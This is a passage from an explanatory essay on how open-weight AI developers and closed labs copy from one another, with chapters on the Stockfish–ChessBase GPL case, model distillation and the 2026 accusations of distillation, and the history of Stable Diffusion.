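The clearest court test of a share-alike licence is the Stockfish team's lawsuit against ChessBase, a German software company. Stockfish is a chess engine, a program that finds strong moves, and volunteers publish it under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who passes on a copy, changed or not, must include the licence text and the source code, the human-readable form of the program. ChessBase sold two engines derived from Stockfish, Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6, without doing so. Stockfish's *Our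 lawsuit against ChessBase* accuses the company of hiding from customers where key parts of the products came from.

The volunteers needed some luck to make their case against Houdini 6, which had been on sale since 2017. Somebody anonymously posted what seemed to be its source code, which closely resembled Stockfish's. *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, on the free chess website Lichess, describes two formal demands that the volunteers sent six weeks apart. In the second, they told ChessBase that it was losing its licence to use Stockfish at all. ChessBase recalled the Fat Fritz 2 discs and stopped selling Houdini 6, but it went on distributing Stockfish in its products. In 2021 two leading developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued in Munich and gave the court evidence that ChessBase had copied extensive parts of the code they had written (Stockfish's *Public court hearing soon!*).

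The two sides settled on 7 November 2022. The terms are in *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022), by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for copyleft licences. ChessBase had to stop distributing Stockfish for a year and could then resume if it followed the licence. It had to appoint a compliance officer, keep a public list of its products that contain free software, and pay the FSFE a penalty for any new breach. According to the Stockfish project, ChessBase also agreed to publish, under the GPL or a compatible licence, neural networks that it offers for use with Stockfish. The volunteers, who describe themselves as unpaid hobbyists, asked for no damages and, according to Lichess, didn't recover their legal fees.

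ChessBase had a known brand, a sales channel and paying customers, but it may have added little to the program. In a statement that Lichess quotes, the Stockfish team said that buyers of Fat Fritz 2 got very little added value for their money. If the team was right, *S* was close to zero, and a copy like that falls behind as soon as the original improves. In 2022 the foundation still called Stockfish the strongest engine available to the public. The lawsuit protected the volunteers' credit and their users' rights, but the project had never needed it to stay ahead.

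### Why weights are harder to protect

The GPL works because programmers own the copyright in the code they write, so anyone who copies it without permission breaks the law. Lawyers disagree about whether anybody owns the copyright in a model's weights, since a program calculated them. Without copyright, a licence on the weights would be only a contract, which would bind a company that accepted the terms but perhaps not one that got the file from somebody else.

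A company can also use weights without distributing them. ChessBase sold programs that ran on customers' own computers, so the GPL's obligations applied. Cursor offers Composer 2 only as an online service, so it doesn't distribute the model. Some software licences, such as the Affero GPL, also cover online services, but they depend on copyright in the same way.

Copying is also hard to prove. Stockfish's developers could compare two programs and point to the copied passages. Further training slightly changes nearly all of a model's weights. An expert with both sets of weights could still see that one came from the other, but the company running the service has no reason to provide its set. A developer identified Composer 2's base model only because Cursor had left clues in its API, the interface through which other programs use the model. The House Homeland Security Committee's report warns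 that a model can pass through several products under new names without anyone disclosing its origin. The committee's chairman and the chairman of the Select Committee on China propose an "AI bill of materials" that would name the models inside a product. They want it for national security, but it would also show open developers who was using their work.

Methods have even less protection. Copyright covers the text of a paper and a particular piece of code, but anyone may write new code for the same idea. The adaptive version of Muon that varunneal describes takes fewer than ten lines of code, not counting one standard routine. A patent could protect a method, but a group that wants everyone to use its work has little reason to apply for one.

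### How much of the lag copying explains

The great majority of documented cases come from companies that publish. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai write long reports with references, and OpenAI's use of YaRN came to light because it released an open-weight model. Anthropic and Google may use Muon in their latest models without anyone outside knowing. Ideas that spread through hiring are even harder to trace. Jordan joined OpenAI, as two leading members of EleutherAI had before him, and people who move bring what they learnt from failures as well as what they published. The table of methods therefore does not show how much closed labs copy in total.

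Closed labs may gain little from copying open models if Lambert is right that they are usually too far ahead to learn much from open developers' reports. Suppose a closed lab has already found three quarters of what open groups publish. With *r* at 2 points a month, copying then adds half a point a month to the lab's progress. Most of its lead would come from its own research and compute, and the lead would remain if open developers stopped publishing. On this view, firms near or behind the open frontier gain most from copying. Cursor's case fits this view. Its previous model, Composer 1.5, scored 44.2 on CursorBench, barely above GLM-5, and Cursor then overtook Claude Opus 4.6 with a new model built on Kimi K2.5.

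The delay *d* protects open-weight companies less than it protects a single project like Stockfish, because they have to read each other's reports, just as closed labs do. Suppose five open companies each discover 0.4 points a month, or 2 points together, and everyone needs three months to apply somebody else's discovery. Each company can immediately use only its own 0.4 points, so a closed lab with the same delay is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points behind each of them on public work, instead of the 6 it would be behind a single project that made all the discoveries. If *S* is 8, the closed lab's lead over each company is 6.8 points instead of 2. Moonshot and Z.ai both released their first large models trained with Muon in July 2025, nine months after Jordan's record, and a closed lab could have moved just as fast.

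Publishing still benefits the five companies. Together they give each member 2 points a month, but a company that could no longer use the others' work would make only its own 0.4 and lose four fifths of its progress. Kimi K2.5, for example, uses a memory-saving form of attention (the step in which a model compares tokens) that DeepSeek published in 2024. Lambert argues that a stronger open community gives these companies more reason to stay close together in cost and performance.

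He thinks this can last only if companies stop turning open tools into better private versions. In comments on his plan for a consortium, readers of Interconnects doubted that they would. One pointed out that companies can share the core of Linux because they compete on the products they build around it. With frontier models, companies compete on the model itself, so every member would have a reason to hold back its best work.

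## How open models copy the frontier labs

Open-weight companies copy too, and they publish much more than the firms they copy. Copying might also explain a puzzle in the company accounts, where open-weight companies keep up as if they got about five times as much out of each unit of compute as frontier labs do.

Copied methods can supply only part of the roughly fivefold efficiency advantage that followers need. A follower that skipped every experiment could make its final runs about five times as large for the same money, but judging by the shares they spent on final runs, Z.ai and MiniMax got only 1.3 and 2.4 times as much final training per dollar as OpenAI. This comparison doesn't count what followers gain by choosing their remaining experiments better. The fivefold requirement also depends on Raschka's 93-day lag. If the lag is instead the eight months that CAISI measured for DeepSeek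 V4 Pro, followers need to be only about 1.7 times as efficient, and copied methods could account for all of that.

### What followers learn without using the model

Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said that the model's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it kept the method secret. Suppose there are nine plausible ways to improve a model and only one works. A lab that tries them in random order will need five tests on average to find it, while a lab that has already seen which one works needs only one.

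DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar training recipes within days of each other. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The similar recipes and timing suggest that the two companies mainly learned from o1 which direction to pursue.

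Closed labs used to disclose much more in their papers. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI published its scaling laws in 2020. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted even the model's size.

People spread technical knowledge that labs leave out of their papers, both by changing jobs and by talking to friends. Two of the three founders of Mistral, the French open-weight company, had worked on LLaMA at Meta. According to Lambert, it is accepted in Silicon Valley that people chat with friends about their labs' latest technical secrets. Chinese companies probably learn less this way, since the vast majority of Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there, as Epoch AI notes.

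A developer can also buy practice tasks. One for a programming agent might contain faulty software, instructions, and a program that checks the repair. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such tasks. A supplier that has built tasks for one lab has a good idea of what other labs will want. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor Kevin Xu expects Chinese suppliers to meet this demand, because the business has low margins and is easy to enter.

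### How distillation works

Distillation uses the closed model itself. In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *w* the probability *q*(*w*) and the student gives it *p*(*w*), the student's penalty is

−Σ q(w) log p(w)

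Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 60% to "large", 30% to "big" and 10% to "huge" as the next word. A student trained on these probabilities learns from one sentence that all three words fit and how well each does. A student trained only on the teacher's text would see just "large".

Companies that sell access to closed models don't give out all these probabilities, so Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't use the original method on them. What people now call distillation is training on the teacher's text. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, and in his other writing, describes a process that goes roughly like this:

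1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems. Good prompts are now often the hardest part to get.
2. The teacher model answers them. Answers that include its reasoning are the most useful for training, which is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code or comparing a result with the known solution.
4. The student trains on the remaining text with the usual next-token penalty.
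5. The student practises similar problems by reinforcement learning, using its own attempts.

The teacher model can also grade answers, write new tasks or clean up existing data, and Lambert says most distillation is this more mundane kind.

The amount of copied text has grown much larger. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, compares well-known public datasets. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from about 190 tokens to 8,300, mostly because the newer answers include long reasoning.

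### What carries over to the student

The argument in Sernau's 2023 memo relied on small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. A few weeks after the memo leaked, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on targeted tests, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT unless the training data heavily covered the task.

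The open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had picked up its style but not its knowledge. A confident, well-organised answer impresses a rater who doesn't check the facts. This training may even encourage models to make things up, because a model that lacks a fact is still penalised less for writing a sentence that resembles ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation would need either an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model to close the gap with ChatGPT.

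Developers soon had both. Early in 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. This was the 26-minute Stanford run that Zemlin celebrated. The same winter, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its own R1, and tried reinforcement learning alone for comparison. The table gives their results on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

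| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ordinary chat model | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | that model plus 1,000 Gemini answers | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen-32B-Zero | reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | the teacher for the row above | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | unpublished | 44.6% | 73.3% |

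After training on 1,000 examples, s1 scored higher than o1-preview in mathematics but 14 points lower in science. Small differences in the mathematics score mean little because each AIME problem is worth more than three points, but the pattern fits the Berkeley finding. A thousand worked answers can teach a habit, such as working longer and checking each step, but they contain very little chemistry. The pattern is milder in DeepSeek's distilled model, which closed 86% of the gap between the ordinary chat model and R1 in mathematics and 58% of the gap in science.

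For a small model, copying a strong teacher also worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Results depend on which teacher is paired with which student. Lambert says that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo found it very hard to switch to the strongest teachers available. Some teachers make a student worse. Students also pick up the teacher's verbal habits, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues use this identity confusion as one measure of how much a model has copied. They warn that distillation can make models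 more alike and less able to handle complex or novel tasks.

### How a student can pass its teacher

A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because the student learns from a score.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and a program finds two of the answers correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.125. The correct attempts are 0.875 above the average and the others are 0.125 below it. Training makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. This doesn't use a teacher model's answers, so the model can keep improving as long as the program grades answers correctly and the problems are hard enough.

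This method fails when the model never succeeds, because it learns nothing from 16 equal scores. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has a 0.16% chance of a success in 16 attempts. If distilled examples first raise its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%. In the blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), AI researcher Beren likewise values distillation mainly for getting reasoning started.

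DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo developed in this way. It first learnt to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Among language models, Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of this to careful distillation from Opus inside the company, although he is describing private training from the outside.

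In reinforcement learning, the student model generally has to learn from its own attempts. If another model solves a problem in a way the student never would, that solution is little help in identifying which of the student's habits to strengthen. Generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a follower can't avoid this by copying. Lambert therefore thinks distillation matters less now than it did before 2025, when copied examples accounted for more of a model's improvement over its base model.

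### Cycles of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues use these channels in a theory of how the gap changes. At the start of an era, a closed lab finishes some promising research, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead. Other labs then work out what it did, with help from distillation, and repeat it in their own models. The gap closes until a closed lab starts the next era.

The theory rests on a different set of tests for each period. The tests for early scaling were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and a harder version of the MMLU exam. The tests for the reasoning era included AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The tests for agents were Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE, which cover software engineering, research and office work.

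Open models took about 17 months to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went on sale in March 2023, and 8.5 months to pass o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. The lag roughly halved again, to 4.8 months, only if the agent era began with Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues say most experts believe it did because the model was so reliable. But GPT-5.2 scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and open models took six months to pass it, only about 30% less than in the reasoning era.

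Although all three eras began with a closed model, open developers did more than copy and published important methods of their own. DeepSeek described GRPO, its way of scoring groups of attempts, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. In November 2024, Ai2 published a recipe for reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and gave the technique the name researchers now use. Moonshot adapted Muon to very large models. With Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it also published its "Agent Swarm", in which a model divides a job among several copies of itself that work in parallel. In a podcast on post-training recipes, Lambert describes Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as closer to DeepSeek-R1's recipe than to DeepSeek V4's.

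These cases show that open-weight companies can make discoveries, but the first company to publish a discovery may not have been the first to make it. Chen's remark about DeepSeek implies that OpenAI already knew some of what the R1 paper revealed. Many of the open advances also reduced the compute needed for an existing ability, which is what a company short of compute would look for.

Lambert thinks open models could take the lead outright if training costs fell by something like a hundredfold. In Interconnects he adds that the leading labs must somehow not learn of the breakthrough. That condition would be awkward for an open company, because publishing the breakthrough would give it to rivals with ten times the compute.

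### The accusations of 2026

Around the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. On 12 February 2026 it sent American lawmakers a memo saying that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on the frontier labs' work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed counts. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, alleged that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since made two larger accusations.

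| Disclosed in 2026 | Accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million, from April to June |
| September | Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai | nearly 200 million |

The June figure comes from a letter to two senators, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The September figure comes from The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The counts cover different companies and periods and may overlap, so they don't show how fast the practice grew.

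Anthropic said Moonshot and MiniMax had mainly sought Claude's skill at programming and using software. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The American government then made the accusation too. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to make Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six companies, including StepFun, and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

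The dates cast doubt on both claims. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Moonshot could have added some Fable examples late in post-training, and MiniMax's quick switch shows how soon a company can start collecting them. But Lambert thinks the time was too short for Fable to have much effect, since copied examples are only the start of a long process. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither had been released by then.

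The Chinese government has denied the charges. Its embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After Kratsios's post, the commerce ministry said the accusations lacked a factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, Deutsche Welle reported. Thinking Machines, an American lab, did use text from Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights.

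DeepSeek answered the charge about R1 in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper. The company told the journal's reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the base model's training data included web pages with AI-written text. Alibaba and Z.ai did not respond to reporters' requests for comment in November 2026.

### How much distillation is worth

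In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs abuse access to closed models, and he wants it stopped. He objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" and would call the offence jailbreaking or abuse, because distillation is a standard technique that academics and small companies depend on. Ai2 used it for Olmo, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models learnt largely from Chinese open-weight models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

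He had already argued in February that the benefit to Chinese companies was smaller than it sounded. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, if each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That could meaningfully improve post-training, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind. But turning the text into a better model was a research problem, and he doubted that anyone could measure how many months the gain took off the lag.

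At $25 per million tokens, the list price for Claude Opus 4.6's output, MiniMax's share of the data would have cost at most $3 million to $8 million, compared with the $142 million it spent on research compute in nine months. Lambert regards buying answers as a way to get more compute, which suits a company that has money but can't buy enough chips.

The American government thinks distillation matters much more. An official familiar with July talks between American and Chinese regulators told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, as does Anthropic, which supports chip controls and competes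 with the companies it accuses.

DeepSeek's researchers have less reason to exaggerate. The News International reports that in October they estimated internally that losing all access to distillation would increase their lag to nine months, from between three and six. By the lag formula, the extra three to six months are equivalent to losing half to three quarters of a developer's effective compute, so distillation would multiply effective compute by two to four. Copied methods add a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, which would bring the combined factor to between about 2.6 and 9, a range that includes the missing factor of five. The two savings may overlap, and the estimate is second-hand, but both forms of copying together could be enough to explain how the followers stay so close.

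Open developers may also copy closed labs. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) writes that if the claims of distillation hold, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp." Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind.

### The rules, and whether the channel is closing

Distillation was not illegal as of mid-November 2026, according to the same Reuters report. The main restrictions are in contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing ones, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission to do so. Lambert says companies rarely enforced such terms before the recent disputes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation.

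The US government has mostly responded to unauthorised distillation with warnings. The White House issued a memorandum in April, and by May a bill had left a committee in Congress. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that month that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that officials accepted ordinary distillation but treated it as theft if it was on an industrial scale and involved fraudulent accounts, evasion or a breach of a company's terms. September's advisory only recommends steps such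 as detecting suspicious use, sharing information and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. November's chip rule restricts computing power but does not cover distillation.

Lambert fears that a hasty law could in effect ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States. He thinks American academics and small companies would lose most, because replacing those models would take more than six months and many researchers would have moved on by then. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, also wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict models.

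Technical defences have probably hindered distillation more than the law has so far. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size but, Z.ai says, matches models with two to three trillion weights.

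Changes in training methods also make copying harder. A follower could once train on a closed model's whole answer, but customers never see the practice environments and prompts that Lambert considers most important for agents. Some of the newest recipes return to something like the distillation of 2015, in which the student writes its own text and one or more teachers supply probabilities for each token. This requires the teacher's weights, so followers can only use open-weight models as teachers. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from.

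Xu thinks losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai more than large ones, because ByteDance has its own video data and Xiaomi has data from its devices. He has also suggested to Lambert that letting some distillation continue might suit the American labs. Companies that rely on it may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and cutting them off could force them to learn.

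## Image generation: Stable Diffusion and its successors

Luke Sernau predicted in 2023 that open models would eclipse Google and OpenAI, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion as a precedent. Stable Diffusion came out with published weights on 22 August 2022, and image generation looked like the best case for open development for years afterwards. The model's main network has about 860 million weights, roughly a two-hundredth as many as BLOOM. It ran on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory, which plenty of people already owned for playing games. Anyone could also judge the results at a glance. A hand with six fingers is easy to spot, whereas checking a language model's summary of a contract means reading the contract. Benkler listed easy checking as one of the conditions for sharing work among volunteers, and image models met it much better than language models did.

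### How a latent diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to take noise out of pictures. In training, the program picks a captioned picture *x*, mixes random noise *ε* into it, and runs the network to estimate the noise. The mixture is

√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where *a* runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). When *a* is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. The penalty is the average squared difference between the estimated noise and the noise the program really added. With a perfect estimate, the program could subtract the noise and recover the picture in one go. Real estimates are rough when there is a lot of noise, so the program makes a new picture gradually. It starts from pure noise, removes a little, estimates again and repeats, typically about 50 times in 2022. A separate text network turns the user's prompt into numbers, which steer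 the estimate at every step.

Each estimate takes a pass through the whole network, which requires a lot of computation if the network works on pixels. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes how to run the process on a compressed picture instead. A pair of networks called an autoencoder learns to compress pictures into a small grid, the latent, and to turn the grid back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion the grid has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the original picture. The diffusion network works only on the grid, which the program decodes once at the end.

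The compression loses some fine detail, so early versions often rendered small lettering and distant faces badly. But the method needed much less compute than diffusion on pixels and was still highly competitive at generating images from text. The paper's stated aim was to let people train diffusion models on limited hardware.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

The training data came from LAION, an almost entirely volunteer collective. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, started it in 2021 with people he had met online. OpenAI had just published the weights of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, but not the 400 million captioned pictures used to train it. LAION set out to build an open equivalent of that dataset. The volunteers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with captions, and used CLIP to remove pairs that didn't match. Their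 second collection, LAION-5B, came out in March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, about a tenth of the candidates. It contains links and captions rather than the pictures themselves.

Volunteers' computers can share the work of filtering training data as easily as they share Folding@home's calculations. But the volunteers who filtered Stable Diffusion's data depended on CLIP, a model that OpenAI, a closed lab, had released for free. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text network to process prompts.

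Paid researchers developed the method behind Stable Diffusion. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) credits Runway, a New York start-up, and Björn Ommer's group at LMU Munich. Stability AI, a London company founded by former hedge-fund manager Emad Mostaque, supplied the processors. It later described itself to investors as a "co-creator" of the model, which annoyed Ommer. "They jumped on this wagon only later on," he told Forbes. The partners had never settled who was in charge. In October 2022 Runway released version 1.5 by itself, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down but soon withdrew the request.

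According to the model's published description, training used 256 NVIDIA A100 processors for about 24 days, or 150,000 processor-hours in total. That is less than a sixth of the processor time for BLOOM's training run. Mostaque put the cost at $600,000 at market prices, or $4 per processor-hour. As with the language models, this figure covers one run, not the experiments or the researchers' pay.

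Volunteers paid none of the $600,000 for Stable Diffusion's training run. They contributed the data, and Stability AI helped with processors for that too. Nobody seems to have counted the hours volunteers gave to LAION, so their share of the whole effort is unknown. Harrison and colleagues say Stability AI's compute grants included $75 million for Amazon's cloud, and Stable Diffusion's run would account for less than 1% of that. So a company's money was essential from the start, but many other companies could have paid that amount.

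### What users added

Within six months, people outside these organisations had built most of the tools that made Stable Diffusion popular.

| Addition | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOMATIC1111's web interface | August 2022 | running the model from a browser page |
| DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion | September 2022 | teaching the model a person or object from a few photographs |
| Civitai | November 2022 | sharing altered models |
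| LoRA for image models | December 2022 | storing a style or character in a small file |
| ComfyUI | January 2023 | joining processing steps together in a diagram |
| ControlNet | February 2023 | making a picture follow a sketch, outline or pose |

Some of these additions were copied from larger firms. Google's researchers published DreamBooth in August 2022 without their code or model, and outsiders rebuilt it for Stable Diffusion within weeks. Microsoft designed LoRA for language models, and Simo Ryu, an independent developer, adapted it to images. A user could then teach the model a painter's style from a couple of dozen pictures on a home computer and share the result as a file of a few megabytes, while the full model took about 4 gigabytes.

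ControlNet was a more original invention. Prompts are a poor way to say exactly where an arm should go, so Lvmin Zhang, a doctoral student at Stanford, and two colleagues let the user supply a drawing as well. ControlNet freezes the original network and trains a copy of the half that processes the incoming picture, giving the copy the drawing too. The copy's output goes back into the original through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the copy changes nothing, and training can't damage what the model already does.

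Users also merged models. Someone who liked the faces from model A and the landscapes from model B could average the two weight by weight, for example as 0.7A + 0.3B. This worked because the models had all started from the same weights, so matching weights still had similar functions. Averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense. People tried many proportions and kept whichever gave the best pictures. Merging was much more common than among language models, where judging the result would take a long series of tests.

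Language-model developers struggle to take improvements back from their users because one model has to serve everybody. Image users avoided this problem by sharing improvements as separate add-ons. Someone who wants watercolours downloads a watercolour file, and no maintainer has to decide whether it belongs in the main model. But each add-on fits only one base model. A LoRA file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 adjusts weight matrices of particular sizes, which a different network doesn't have. Every new base model therefore starts with no add-ons, which is one reason people kept using version 1.5 for years.

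### Who sold products built on it

Stable Diffusion's licence banned a list of harmful uses but allowed commercial ones, and it didn't require companies to pay or to publish their improvements. Many companies used the model on these terms, including Lensa, a photo app that generated portraits of its customers and topped the app-store charts in December 2022.

NovelAI, which sold a story-writing service, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a large collection of tagged drawings and began selling an anime generator in October 2022. Within days, an intruder stole the weights and put them online. Hobbyists merged the stolen model into many of the anime models that spread over the next year, which gave the open-source community improvements that NovelAI had not released.

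That same month, NovelAI also voluntarily published an explanation of its changes, including a way to group training images by shape so that they don't all have to be cropped to squares. Stability AI cited this post in its 2023 report on its next large model, SDXL, when describing the same practice. NovelAI then built its third image model on SDXL. Copying therefore went in both directions, although only the work NovelAI had published came back legitimately.

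Midjourney's use of Stable Diffusion is harder to establish. According to Harrison and colleagues, Stability AI claimed in a leaked investor presentation that it had contributed meaningfully to Midjourney. Users understood that a test mode Midjourney offered in August 2022 drew on Stable Diffusion. Artists who sued both companies in January 2023 alleged that Midjourney's product relied on the model. In October, the judge told them to clarify whether they objected to this, to Midjourney's own training, or to both. Midjourney described version 4, released in November 2022, as a new design trained in-house, so the documented link covers a few months at most. Midjourney hasn't published the weights of its image models.

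### Stability AI's decline and Black Forest Labs

Other people's products succeeded commercially, but Stability AI couldn't cover its costs. The company raised $101 million in October 2022 and spent the first half of 2023 trying to raise more at a valuation of $4 billion. Harrison and colleagues report that it got only a small loan convertible into shares. By June 2023 it had overdue taxes and had missed payroll, and its head of research and chief operating officer had left. Forbes later reported that the company had expected to spend $99 million on compute and $54 million on wages in 2023, against revenue of $11 million.

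In March 2024 Forbes reported that Robin Rombach and other researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left Stability AI. Mostaque resigned as chief executive days later. New investors rescued the company that June.

Stability AI was meanwhile withholding the weights of its best model. It announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024 and sold the Large version through its own service. An early ranking described in *Image Generators in the Arena* placed Stable Diffusion 3 second, with 1,156 points to Midjourney v6's 1,176. But in June, Stability AI published weights for the smaller Medium version.

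Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* shows how much difference that made. Visitors to the site see two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and choose one. The votes produce Elo scores, on which a lead of *d* points means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the September 2026 version of the leaderboard, Stable Diffusion 3 Large has 838 points and Medium has 720, so voters would choose Large about two times in three. Users complained that Medium mangled human bodies, and Civitai temporarily banned it because of its licence. In October 2024 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which scores 839, but the company's former researchers had already published an equally good model.

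Rombach and several colleagues launched Black Forest Labs in August 2024 with a family of models called FLUX.1. The company sold the strongest, FLUX.1 [pro] (890 points), only as a service. It published FLUX.1 [dev] (841) under a licence that restricted commercial use. It also published a faster, weaker version (803) that anyone could use for any purpose.

The company has kept to this pattern. According to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*, the top FLUX.2 models are available only through the service, and the largest downloadable one has a non-commercial licence. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *生图AI模型FLUX 3 Image发布* (2026) that Black Forest Labs began selling FLUX 3 Image on 2 October 2026 and promised an open version within weeks. The open version, released 13 days later, was a smaller model, FLUX 3 Image Klein. The newest model, announced on 3 December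 in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), is again a paid service, although businesses can license the weights.

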